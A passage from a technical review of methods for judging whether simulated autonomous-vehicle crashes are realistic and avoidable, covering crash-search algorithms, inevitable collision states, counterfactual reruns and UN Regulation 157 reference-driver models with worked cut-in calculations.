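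That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because none of the five attributes describes how the vehicles moved before impact. If a simulated car jumped a whole lane sideways in a tenth of a second and caused a rear-end collision on a dry road in clear daylight, the crash would count as identical to a real one. The category "rear end" also does not record whether the autonomous vehicle hit another car or was hit by one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are limited, and recommend adding manoeuvres, relative positions and motion.

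A simulated crash may be genuine even if it resembles no reported crash. DeepScenario produced collisions with pedestrians in the rain, while the California reports contained none. Such collisions can obviously happen, and a small set of reports is likely to miss some kinds of crash. A tester can treat an unusual crash type as a reason to check the simulator more closely, but should not reject the crash just because no report describes one like it.

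People can also judge realism directly. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed drivers watched 40 videos of generated scenes and rated their plausibility at 4.765 out of 5 on average. All the videos came from the researchers' own generator, ScenGE. The drivers saw no real crashes or deliberately absurd ones for comparison, so the study doesn't show how low they would have rated an implausible scene.

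### Re-enactment on a closed road

The strongest check is to stage the situation with real vehicles. Liu and colleagues did this for two situations of the kind that ScenGE generates. ScenGE gives a language model traffic rules and descriptions of typical accidents, uses it to invent a threat, and then moves background cars to block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. On a closed road, the researchers staged a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind an obstruction, and a left turn across the path of an accelerating scooter. They ran each situation 15 times with an autonomous vehicle.

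The vehicle failed to react to the pedestrian in time in 11 of 15 runs. In the left turn, it failed to change its path to avoid the scooter in 9 of 15. The researchers had limited the vehicle's speed for safety, which they say made the situations easier. They call the results definitive evidence that their scenarios identify physical risks and not just flaws of simulation.

The trial shows only that people can stage situations similar to generated scenes and that at least one real vehicle handles them badly. It does not test whether a particular simulated crash would happen again on the road. The trial defined failure as a late or missing reaction, not a collision, and the paper gives no threshold for how late was too late. The layout was similar to a generated scene, but the researchers do not report reproducing its distances and speeds. Citing commercial confidentiality, they do not identify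 the vehicle, and they do not report that it used any of the driving policies that had crashed in their simulations.

With only 15 runs, the percentages are also imprecise. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 48% to 89% for the pedestrian and 36% to 80% for the scooter, so it is unclear from the trial which situation was harder for the vehicle. The researchers report no runs with a human driver, which would have shown whether the pedestrian appeared too late for anyone to stop.

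A stricter re-enactment would compare how the same policy handles the same scene in simulation and in reality. Song and colleagues describe a method by Reisgys and colleagues, who compare a system's responses in simulation and on a proving ground and accept the simulation model if the difference stays within a set tolerance. A tester could not practically do this for every generated crash, and could not do it safely for many high-speed ones. Re-enacting a sample of the crashes that have passed the easier checks would still give some idea of how many of the rest could happen outside the simulator.

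## Could any driving have avoided the crash?

A crash that could happen on a real road may still have been unavoidable for the ego vehicle. Testers check this by choosing an alternative way of driving and seeing whether it would have prevented the collision. The alternative can be a path that a computer finds afterwards, an ideal driver, a different driving policy that takes over shortly before the impact, or a rule of thumb about space and stopping distance. These tests can disagree about the same crash, mostly because they differ in when the alternative driving starts and how much information about later events it can use.

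### The cut-in worked out by hand

The cut-in example is simple enough to solve on paper. Suppose the ego vehicle has no room to steer and can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It doesn't have to stop. It only has to slow from 20 m/s to the other car's 12 m/s before the gap closes, which uses up

8² / (2 × 8) = 4 m

of the gap. Until the brakes act, the gap shrinks by 8 m every second. The longest delay that still avoids the crash is therefore

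(gap − 4) / 8 seconds,

or 2.0 seconds for the cut-in at 20 m and 1.0 second for the one at 12 m. At 3.5 m the gap is too short even with no delay at all, though braking at once would reduce the closing speed at impact from 8 m/s to about 2.8 m/s.

At 3.5 m, only steering could prevent the collision, and only if there were room. The ego vehicle has 0.44 seconds to move aside. If the two cars overlap by half a metre, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², which good tyres can supply on a dry road. Once the other car is fully in front, they overlap by a car's width, about 1.8 m, and the necessary acceleration rises to about 19 m/s², nearly twice that of gravity. Steering can therefore prevent the crash only while the other car is still entering the lane.

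These answers also depend on the braking the tester assumes. On a slippery road where the car manages only 2 m/s², it needs 16 m to brake instead of 4 m. The car then has half a second to start braking after the cut-in at 20 m, and no braking can prevent a crash after the cut-in at 12 m.

### Searching for an escape with the future known

Most generated crashes involve several vehicles and curved paths, so the tester needs a program to look for a way to avoid the crash. After the crash generator STRIVE finds a crash, it runs a second search, which Rempe and colleagues call solution optimisation. This search starts from the crash and changes the list of numbers that encodes the ego vehicle's future motion until the ego vehicle avoids the collision, while keeping every other vehicle on the path that led to the crash.

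The program pursues two objectives over 200 rounds. For the other vehicles, it adjusts their lists Z to minimise

‖Y_crash − Y‖² − α log p(Z),

where Y_crash stands for their paths in the crash, Y for their current paths, p(Z) for the probability that the traffic model gives to the lists, and α for a small weight. The program cannot simply leave these lists alone, because the network models how drivers respond to each other. A change to the ego vehicle's list shifts the other cars too, and the program has to push them back. For the ego vehicle, it adjusts the list z to minimise

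−w log p(z) + C,

where C penalises overlap with other vehicles and with areas that are not road, and w is another small weight. The first term favours paths that resemble human driving.

The program also extends the ego vehicle's path to 8 seconds, 2 seconds past the end of the scene. Without the extra time, it could accept an escape that leaves the ego vehicle about to hit something else. If the search still fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scene.

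They tried this with the ego vehicle replaying the recorded human driver's path, and again with it following a rule-based policy that responded to traffic but could not change lanes. The search found an escape in 82.4% of the crashes with the replayed driver and 86.8% of those with the rule-based policy. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the rule-based policy crashed in 27.4% of fewer than 500 scenes, which is fewer than 140 crashes.

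The solution rate also depends on the generator. Rempe and colleagues built a simpler one that changes the acceleration of a single chosen adversary and has no learned model of traffic. In scenes where both generators caused a crash with the replayed driver, the search found an escape in 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes and 73.4% of the simpler generator's. When STRIVE chooses which vehicle should hit the ego vehicle, it ignores any vehicle behind it, a rule Rempe and colleagues added to avoid malicious rear-end collisions. This rule favors a higher solution rate, because the crashes from behind that still occurred were the most likely to have no solution. A generator that permits rear-end attacks would probably have a lower solution rate even if its other crashes were just as easy to escape.

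If the program finds a collision-free path, the crash was avoidable, provided that the program's model of the car and its check for overlap are accurate enough. If it finds none, an escape may still exist, because the program improves one starting path in small steps, beginning from the crash, and may never reach an escape that requires something quite different, such as passing on the other side. The 17.6% and 13.2% of crashes without a solution are therefore better read as upper limits on the share that no driving could have avoided.

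The search also uses the adversary's whole path from the first instant, which no driver has, so the ego vehicle can start avoiding a car before that car does anything unusual. In the cut-in at 3.5 m, if the ego vehicle begins to brake gently, at 2 m/s², four seconds before the other car enters the lane, it will have slowed to 12 m/s by then and the gap will be 19.5 m. The search could therefore count the crash as solvable. But a driver who slowed that much whenever a car in the next lane might pull in would make very little progress, so this solution is evidence of a defect only if there was an earlier sign of the cut-in, such as an indicator or a drift towards the lane line.

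### States from which no escape exists

A search has to be repeated for every crash, but researchers can instead work out in advance which situations still allow an escape. Robotics researchers call a situation an inevitable collision state if every way of driving from it ends in a collision. To find these states, they compute reachable sets, which contain all the positions and speeds that a vehicle can reach in a given time with its brakes, tyres and steering. A collision is inevitable if every path through those sets meets another road user.

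In the cut-in with no room to steer, the boundary is a gap equal to the square of the closing speed divided by 16. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, that is the 4 m already calculated. A policy that does nothing crosses the boundary 2.0 seconds after the cut-in at 20 m and 1.0 second after the one at 12 m. The cut-in at 3.5 m puts the ego vehicle past it immediately. Every vehicle that crashes crosses this boundary, because no action can prevent a collision a millisecond before contact. The tester therefore has to know whether the policy had time to act before entering an inevitable collision state, since being in one shortly before impact does not excuse the policy.

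Exact boundaries are hard to compute when several vehicles interact, so Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, trained a neural network to approximate one. They gave each instant a score h, which is −1 if every other vehicle is more than 0.1 m from the ego vehicle and 18 otherwise. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = min over ego policies of ( max over future times of h ).

The maximum gives the value at the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum gives the lowest such value that any way of driving can achieve. The ego vehicle can avoid a crash if and only if V(s) ≤ 0, and the states that meet this condition form the "largest feasible region."

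The formula has no maximum over what the other drivers might do. A state can therefore be in the region because traffic usually behaves a certain way, even though an attacker could force a crash from it.

Watching one policy drive cannot reveal every situation in which a crash is avoidable, since a better policy might have escaped where this one crashed. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded 300,000 instances of interaction, using two driving agents in ordinary traffic and one of the same agents against a trained adversary. In training the network, they weighted an error nine times as heavily when an action was safer than the network's estimate as when it was more dangerous, which pulls the estimate towards the best action in the data. But the network may not learn about an escape that none of the recorded agents tried.

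Chen and colleagues used the network to restrain an adversary in the CARLA simulator. The adversary earned a reward for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's route, but only while the ego vehicle remained in the feasible region. This limit reduced collision rates from 37.5% to 5.0% on one map and from 30.0% to 5.71% on another. In the crashes on the first map, the restrained adversary was 6.25 m away on average when the ego vehicle first left the region, compared with 10.57 m for the unrestrained one, so the ego vehicle had a chance to escape until the two cars were closer together.

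The distances come from the same network that restrained the adversary, so they show that the adversary learned to respect the network's boundary, but not that the boundary is in the right place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region is unstable when they change the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. They chose 0.1 m and 18 partly because these values kept the network's average output near zero, a criterion unrelated to a car's brakes or tyres.

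A tester can check a learned boundary against a case with a known answer. In FREA's figures, the infeasible area grows as the ego vehicle goes faster, as it should, but that confirms only the direction of the effect. A stronger test would be to give the network the cut-in and check whether it puts the boundary near 4 m when steering is impossible. FREA's data would be a poor basis for this test because the ego vehicle's typical speed was 6 m/s, far below the 20 m/s in the example.

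*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined such a region with a more realistic adversary. At each step, a model trained on recorded traffic ranks the adversary's possible combinations of acceleration and turning rate, and the program keeps the 20 most probable. It then picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle while still leaving the ego vehicle an escape. If none of the 20 leaves an escape, it picks the least bad one according to the network.

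They tested the method without the region on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The collision rate rose from 76.1% to 82.7%, and the solution rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%. Including the region therefore reduced crashes only slightly while greatly increasing the share of scenes that a competent driver could handle, at least by their measure.

That measure differs from STRIVE's. Cui and colleagues first replayed the recorded ego vehicle to count collisions, then tested whether a neural-network policy called DiffusionPlanner could avoid them. When it succeeds, it shows that the crash could be avoided without hindsight, which is stronger evidence than a solution found by STRIVE's search. When it fails, the cause may be DiffusionPlanner's own limitations. A rival generator, ADV-BMT, had a solution rate of 32.4%, and Cui and colleagues conclude that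 most of its collisions were theoretically unavoidable. This does not follow, because a better driver might have avoided many of them.

The comparison may also favour SaFeR, because DiffusionPlanner drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions used to train the region and was then used to judge the results. Cui and colleagues also don't specify whether the solution rate covers every scene or only those that produced a collision in the first run. A tester should therefore not treat their 86.5% and STRIVE's 86.8% as results of the same test.

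### Rewinding the crash and substituting another policy

A counterfactual rerun returns the simulation to a moment before the impact and replaces the ego vehicle's driving from there. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) used such reruns to sort crashes at a simulated junction without traffic lights. In one scene, the ego vehicle went straight while an oncoming car turned across its path. In the other, a car crossed from a side road. The tested policy was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that could brake and accelerate but not steer around obstacles.

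The other cars drove according to policies trained by reinforcement learning to reach their destinations without collisions. Nishiyama and colleagues prepared 50 policies that drove very differently from each other and another 50 that drove much alike. They ran 15,000 simulations per scene with each set. When a crash occurred, they rewound the simulation by 2.0 seconds, a figure from research on drivers' reaction times, and resumed it with a change to the ego vehicle.

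They define two kinds of avoidable crash. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of the tested policy.

- A crash is a planner-specific avoidable failure if some other permitted setting θ′ would have led to a run without a collision, starting from the rewound state.
- A crash is a generic avoidable failure if a separate safety-first policy, starting from the same state, finishes without a collision.

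For the first definition, an optimisation program tried up to 100 combinations of three settings, which governed how hard the policy braked and how wide an area it checked for other vehicles. The researchers ran the safety-first policy only if every combination failed. In that policy, a network estimates the chance of a collision if the ego vehicle takes a given action now and then drives at random. At each step, the policy draws 30 random actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

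| Scene and other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safety-first policy | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming turn, similar drivers | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 (28%) |
| Oncoming turn, varied drivers | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 (10%) |
| Crossing, similar drivers | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 (48%) |
| Crossing, varied drivers | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 (34%) |

The paper's text gives the unavoidable share, 80 of 235, as about one quarter, but it is just over a third. The error matters because Nishiyama and colleagues use this share to argue for varied drivers. The advantage of varied drivers is large for the oncoming turn and more modest at the crossing, where the comparison group has only 23 crashes.

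Nishiyama and colleagues describe an unavoidable failure as one that a planner cannot escape however it behaves. Their procedure establishes something weaker, because it tries at most 100 settings and one substitute policy. The substitute is an imperfect driver that chooses from only 30 options and judges each by what would happen if the car then drove at random. A better substitute could show that some of the 134 crashes in the last column were avoidable, but it could not make any avoidable crash unavoidable.

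The test still identified some crashes that are not worth much of a developer's time. The collisions in one group near the start of the route were all unavoidable. The researchers inspected them and found that another car had left its course and driven aggressively at the ego vehicle.

The 2.0-second window is also less strict than its link to human reaction time suggests. The substitute acts as soon as the simulation resumes, whereas a person who needed two seconds to react to something visible at that moment would not begin to brake until impact. The window also suits slow vehicles better than fast ones. In this simulator the ego vehicle had a top speed of 2 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 1 m/s², so it could always stop within two seconds. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop even when braking at 8 m/s².

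### When the alternative is the same policy with other settings

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial partner's path planner and counted a collision as avoidable if some other configuration of the planner would have prevented it. This definition is practical because it needs neither an expert's judgement nor a model of good driving, and every avoidable crash comes with a configuration that prevents it.

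Calò and colleagues compared two ways of finding avoidable collisions. The sequential approach, based on industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then looks for a configuration that avoids it. The combined approach searches for both at once. The combined approach found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the sequential approach found none. Calò and colleagues explain that a search for collisions alone may produce only crashes so severe that no configuration can prevent them. The sequential approach may therefore find no avoidable collisions even when some exist.

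The objection to the definition is that it measures a policy against its own limitations, so it excuses more crashes when the design is worse. If a planner has no setting that allows it to change lanes, a crash it could have avoided only by changing lanes counts as unavoidable, even though the missing manoeuvre is the defect a developer should hear about.

In the STRIVE experiments, Rempe and colleagues discarded the crashes for which the solution search failed, then tried all the settings in their grid on the rule-based policy. Most of the head-on crashes and most of the crashes from behind happened under every setting, because the policy could not leave its lane. By the reconfiguration test these crashes are unavoidable, but the search had already found a way to avoid each of them. The policy also collided in 3.2% of the unmodified recorded scenes, even when the researchers chose the best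 settings for each scene separately. Those collisions were avoidable too, since the human driver got through the same scenes without crashing.

Reconfiguring the policy can also make too many crashes count as avoidable. A setting that prevents one crash may cause others, and a planner allowed to crawl can avoid almost any crash. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their policy on generated crashes as well as ordinary driving, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the difficult scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. Nishiyama and colleagues describe a crash in which the policy braked behind a stopped car and then accelerated into it. A wider area of attention would have prevented the crash, but they warn that it could change the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

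Trying many settings makes it more likely that one will avoid the crash by luck, just as repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. One of 100 settings may avoid a crash only because it changes the timing a little. A tester can check for this by repeating the successful run with the adversary slightly earlier, later or faster. If the car crashes in these runs, the first success was probably luck. The tester should also try the new setting in ordinary traffic before calling it a repair.

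The two definitions that Nishiyama and colleagues use are best kept separate, because a crash that other settings prevent may need only tuning, while one that only the safety-first policy prevents may point to something the tested policy cannot do at all. In the crossing scene with varied drivers, only the safety-first policy could prevent 53 of the 235 crashes. A tester who tried only other settings would have added those 53 to the 80 unavoidable crashes and excused 133, or 57% of the total.

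### A rule about space and stopping distance

Reruns take computing time, and a simple rule can give a label from the crash log alone. The one in *Teach-to-Crash* uses the last two seconds before impact. Ghazal and colleagues count a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in that period, the ego vehicle has at least 5 m of space to the side, or the clear distance ahead exceeds

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m,

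where v is the ego vehicle's own speed, 6.5 m/s² is the assumed braking and 1.5 m is a safety margin. They state that they chose these numbers themselves and did not take them from a validated standard.

At 20 m/s, the required distance is 32.3 m. For the cut-in with no room to steer, the rule can have the strange result that a crash is unavoidable at a longer gap but avoidable at a shorter one. In the 20 m case, the impact comes 2.5 seconds after the other car enters the lane, so the two-second window opens half a second after entry. The gap is then 16 m and shrinking, so the crash counts as unavoidable. In the 12 m case, the impact comes 1.5 seconds after entry, so the window opens half a second before the other car arrives. If the lane ahead was empty until the car arrived, the clear distance exceeded 32.3 m and the crash counts as avoidable. The same applies at 3.5 m, even though braking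 could not have prevented that crash.

This reading depends on what "clear distance ahead" means, which Ghazal and colleagues do not define. If it includes a car that is ahead but still in the next lane, all three crashes become unavoidable. The closing speed is 8 m/s in each case, so the other car is 16 m ahead two seconds before impact.

| Gap at entry | Longest delay before braking at 8 m/s² | Label if only cars in the ego lane count | Label if the car in the next lane counts too |
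|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 12 m | 1.0 s | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| 3.5 m | None is short enough | Avoidable | Unavoidable |

Neither reading matches the calculation by hand, for two reasons. First, the formula gives the distance needed to stop completely, which is right for a stationary obstacle but far too long for a car moving at 12 m/s. Replacing the ego vehicle's speed with the closing speed reduces the required distance to 6.4 m. The second reason is the counting of instants before the cut-in, when the lane was still clear. If the tester uses the closing speed and starts the window no earlier than the other car's move into the lane, the 20 m and 12 m crashes count as avoidable and the 3.5 m crash does not.

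The test for space to the side has a similar weakness because it ignores time. If the neighbouring lane is empty, 5 m of space makes even the 3.5 m crash avoidable under this test, although the ego vehicle has only 0.44 seconds to move into that space.

The published rates suggest the rule is sensitive to speed. Ghazal and colleagues ran their generators with the ego vehicle's target speed at 60 mph and at 48 mph. For ChatScene, which builds scenes from written descriptions, the share of crashes that were avoidable under the rule rose from 23.56% at 60 mph to 78.65% at 48 mph. For PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm, it stayed at about 31%. The formula requires about 57 m of clear road at 60 mph and about 37 m at 48 mph. The shorter requirement may explain part of ChatScene's increase, but the slower ego vehicle also had different crashes, and the figures don't show how much each change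 contributed. At the higher speed setting, 84.06% of the crashes from Ghazal and colleagues' own generator were avoidable under the rule when a learned driving policy was in control, compared with 39.80% for CARLA's built-in autopilot.

With these corrections, the rule could still be useful as a first filter that needs little computation. Ghazal and colleagues claim no more for it than this, and they propose analyzing reachable states as future work.

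### How far to rewind and whether the adversary may react

The length of the rewind determines which mistakes a rerun can detect. With a two-second rewind, the substitute starts with the ego vehicle's speed and position, so the rerun tests only the response to an emergency and cannot show that the policy was driving too fast beforehand. If the ego vehicle had approached the cut-in at 15 m/s, the closing speed would have been 3 m/s, and the gap would have shrunk by only about 0.6 m while the ego vehicle braked to match the other car's speed. Even the cut-in at 3.5 m would then have left the ego vehicle almost a full second before it had to brake.

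But if the rewind is long, the substitute takes over well before the crash and may never face the emergency, so Nishiyama and colleagues kept their rewind short.

A tester can avoid choosing one number by rerunning the crash from several moments and recording the last one from which the substitute still escapes. In the 12 m cut-in, a substitute that brakes at once at 8 m/s² avoids the crash if it takes over at any moment up to 1.0 second after the other car enters the lane. This is more useful than a label because the tester can compare it with the moment the danger became visible. If the last chance to escape came before anything unusual happened, escaping required hindsight, whereas if it came a second after the danger became visible, the policy had a second to act.

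The rerun also needs a rule for how other road users behave. STRIVE's solution search keeps their paths fixed, which preserves the original threat but can make a crash look more or less avoidable than it was. As in replayed traffic, a car behind may run into an ego vehicle that brakes, which rules out an escape that would have worked if that car had reacted. The ego vehicle can also dodge an adversary that keeps to its old path, even though an attacker would have followed it.

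In the experiments by Nishiyama and colleagues, the other cars kept their policies and could respond to the substitute policy. This is more realistic for ordinary traffic, but it makes a disappearing crash harder to interpret. Their simulator is deterministic, so the original policy would have crashed again from the same state, which means the change of driving prevented the crash. But it may have done so only by prompting the other driver to give way.

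Where the simulator allows it, the tester can run the scenario once with the adversary reacting and once with its path fixed, while bystanders react normally in both. If the ego vehicle can escape in both versions, the case for a defect is strong. If it can escape only when the adversary reacts, it needed the other driver's help. If it can escape only when the adversary's path is fixed, the reacting adversary was able to pursue it, and whether that excuses the policy depends on whether the adversary represents an attacker or a careless driver.

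## Would a careful and competent driver have avoided it?

A substitute that brakes the instant a car cuts in can avoid crashes that no person could. A reference driver sets a human standard because it needs time to notice the danger, decide and start braking. The attribution rate is the share of generated crashes that the reference driver avoids, so it depends on the delays and braking that the tester chooses.

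### The standard in UN Regulation No. 157

The best-known version of this test comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed within a lane without driver input, at up to 130 km/h under the 2023 text and 60 km/h under the original. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, mostly motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt from the regulation systems already approved under a newer UN regulation on automated driving.

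Under the 2023 text, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains how to judge whether a collision is preventable when a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. A collision is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The annex offers two models of this driver as guidance and notes that an automated system may prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

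The regulation uses these models to define in advance which situations a system must handle, while crash researchers apply them after a simulated crash.

### The Japanese reference driver

One of the two models has the same delays as the careful driver model of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The driver perceives a risk once the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Smaller deviations count as normal wandering.
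2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes begin to act.
4. Braking rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², where g is the acceleration of gravity.

The modelled driver never steers. The association took the 0.4 seconds from experiments with people, and the 0.75 seconds matches the figure that Japanese police and courts use, as Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. Under the regulation, a cut-in does not count as dangerous if the time to collision is above 2 seconds. When the car ahead brakes instead of cutting in, the 0.4 seconds begin once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

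In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the other car at 12 m/s, so the gap closes at 8 m/s. If the clock starts when the other car enters the lane, and the brakes reach full force at once, the driver needs

8 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 8² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 9.2 + 4.2 = 13.4 m.

The Japanese driver therefore avoids the crash at 20 m but not at 12 m or 3.5 m. At 12 m, the brakes begin to act with 2.8 m left, and the driver hits the other car at about 4.6 m/s instead of 8 m/s.

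The simple calculation leaves out the gradual build-up of braking, which raises the necessary gap to about 15.7 m. The driver still avoids the crash at 20 m, even if the reaction time is counted only from when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, but the margin is then just 0.3 m.

The perception rule can help the driver because the other car drifts before it reaches the lane line. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide, starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. It passes the 0.375 m threshold about half a second before it enters the ego vehicle's lane. In the 12 m case, the gap when it passes the threshold is 15.8 m, and the driver just avoids the crash. If the car moves sideways at 1.2 m/s, the driver hits it. When a crash is this close to the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable, a tester should run the full model on the other car's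 recorded path.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The driver in the Japanese model either does nothing or brakes as hard as the model allows. The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who can anticipate a collision and brake in proportion to the danger. It is called fuzzy because its two danger scores can take any value from 0 to 1.

The model first checks whether the other car's sideways movement matters. The other car must be ahead, slower than the ego vehicle and moving towards it. It must also be on course to close the sideways distance before the ego vehicle could pass it completely, with a margin of 0.1 seconds. If all of this is true, the model compares the gap d with a safe distance and an unsafe distance:

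score = (d_safe − d) / (d_safe − d_unsafe).

The score is 0 when the gap is at least the safe distance and 1 when it is below the unsafe distance.

The critical score, CFS, describes an immediate danger of collision. While the ego vehicle holds its speed and closes on the other car at speed v, its two distances are

d_safe = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6).

Here 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking and 6 m/s² is the ego vehicle's maximum braking in the model. The gap is critical if comfortable braking after the reaction time would no longer be enough.

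The proactive score, PFS, covers the possibility that the other car might suddenly brake to a stop. With u for the ego vehicle's speed and w for the other car's speed, the distances are

d_safe = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 6) − w² / (2 × 7).

The model assumes the other car can brake at up to 7 m/s². It also keeps a margin of 2 m between the cars after both have stopped, which it subtracts from the gap before computing this score.

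The braking, b, then follows from the scores:

b = 4 + 2 × CFS if CFS is above 0

b = 4 × PFS if CFS is 0.

The driver starts to brake after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and the deceleration increases by 12.65 m/s² each second until it reaches b.

At the speeds in the cut-in example, the critical score starts to rise below a gap of 14 m and reaches 1 at 11.3 m. The proactive score starts to rise at about 59 m and reaches 1 at about 40 m. With a cut-in at 20 m, the fuzzy driver therefore brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² and avoids the crash. With a cut-in at 12 m, the critical score is 0.75 and the driver brakes at 5.5 m/s². Ignoring the build-up of braking, this uses 11.8 m of the gap, so the driver avoids the crash by 20 cm. With a cut-in at 3.5 m, the driver can't avoid the crash.

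The Japanese driver brakes harder than the fuzzy driver but crashes at 12 m because it starts 0.4 seconds later. If the calculation includes the build-up of braking, the fuzzy driver also needs more than 12 m when it starts reacting as the other car reaches the lane line. But its sideways check can trigger as soon as the other car moves towards the ego vehicle. If the other car drifts across at 1 m/s, the fuzzy driver's brakes begin to act shortly before that car enters the lane, and it avoids the crash comfortably.

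The United Nations regulation has a separate cut-in requirement for the automated system itself. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

which corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². The requirement applies if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The time to collision is measured when its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

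| Driver | Delay | Braking | Gap needed at a closing speed of 8 m/s | Cut-in at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 13.4 m | Crashes |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | Up to 6 m/s² | 11.3 m | Avoids |
| Regulation's rule for the system | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 8.1 m | Must avoid |
| Substitute that brakes at once | None | 8 m/s² | 4 m | Avoids |

The table leaves out the time braking takes to build up and measures all times from when the other car reaches the lane line. The regulation's rule starts timing slightly later, but if the other car moves across at 1 m/s, the gap is still 9.6 m when its tyre reaches the reference point. The regulation therefore requires a system to avoid a crash that, by this simple calculation, the Japanese driver does not avoid.

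### Waymo's driver with eyes on the conflict

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses its own reference driver. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes tests in which another road user starts a conflict and the vehicle has to take urgent evasive action. The tests compare the system with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

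A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than an average driver, because some real drivers are drunk or looking at a phone when a conflict begins. A policy also cannot meet this standard through attentiveness alone. A computer that never looks away could have fewer crashes than people overall and still respond worse than a person who is watching the road.

Kusano and colleagues include serious injuries as well as collisions in their metrics. A policy can fail a test that considers severity even where the reference driver also crashes. In the 12 m cut-in, the policy hits the other car at 8 m/s, while the Japanese driver hits it at 4.6 m/s. An avoidability label alone would not show this difference.

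Waymo applied the method to its service in San Francisco and Phoenix, using simulations built from test-track recordings, real driving and simulated sensor data. The paper shows that a human reference can serve as an acceptance criterion outside motorways. But Waymo assessed its own system in a simulator calibrated with its own data, so the paper is not independent evidence that the company chose the right reference.

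### Oncoming cars that turn or swerve

The regulation's three situations all involve traffic moving in the same direction. Tran and colleagues extended the Japanese driver model to two situations with oncoming traffic. In one, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the ego vehicle's side of the road. In the other, the oncoming car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to get around an obstacle, then returns to its own.

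The driver model first needed a rule for when the driver would notice the danger, because a threshold for wandering within a lane does not fit a U-turn. In the U-turn, the driver perceives a risk when a corner of the oncoming car enters any lane in the ego vehicle's direction of travel. In the swerve, the driver perceives a risk when the oncoming car enters the ego vehicle's own lane. The delays and braking, including the build-up over 0.6 seconds, are those of the Japanese model.

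They simulated this driver at each combination of speeds and distances, and labeled a scenario avoidable if the driver did not collide and unavoidable if it did. (In one sentence, the researchers describe avoidable scenarios as those where braking is insufficient, but this contradicts their formal definition and their use of the labels.) The boundary can be sharp. In their example lane configuration, with the ego vehicle traveling at 20 km/h and the oncoming car turning at 10 km/h, the driver crashes if the turn starts 15 m away and avoids the crash if it starts 16 m away.

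They then tested seven driving systems, the modular Autoware and six end-to-end agents, on avoidable scenarios close to the boundary. At an ego speed of 14 km/h, every system ran the same ten scenarios three times each. The table counts a scenario if the system crashed in at least one run.

| System | U-turns with a crash (of 4) | Swerves with a crash (of 6) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 0 | 2 | 2 |
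| LAV | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TransFuser | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| InterFuser | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Latent TransFuser | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Late Fusion | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Geometric Fusion | 2 | 6 | 8 |

All the U-turn crashes in the table happened when the ego vehicle was one lane further from the oncoming traffic. The researchers suggest that the systems may attend less to an oncoming car when it is not in the neighbouring lane. The reference driver, by contrast, starts to react as soon as the car enters the lane in between.

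Autoware could also drive faster than the other agents, so the researchers tested it at up to 40 km/h. Across all speeds, it crashed in 21 of 48 avoidable scenarios (4 of 24 U-turns and 17 of 24 swerves). In the logs, Autoware usually detected the oncoming car's position fairly accurately but misjudged where the car was going. In one U-turn, 1.7 seconds before impact, it predicted that the car would drive diagonally across several lanes and off the road. It corrected the prediction one second later, 0.7 seconds before impact.

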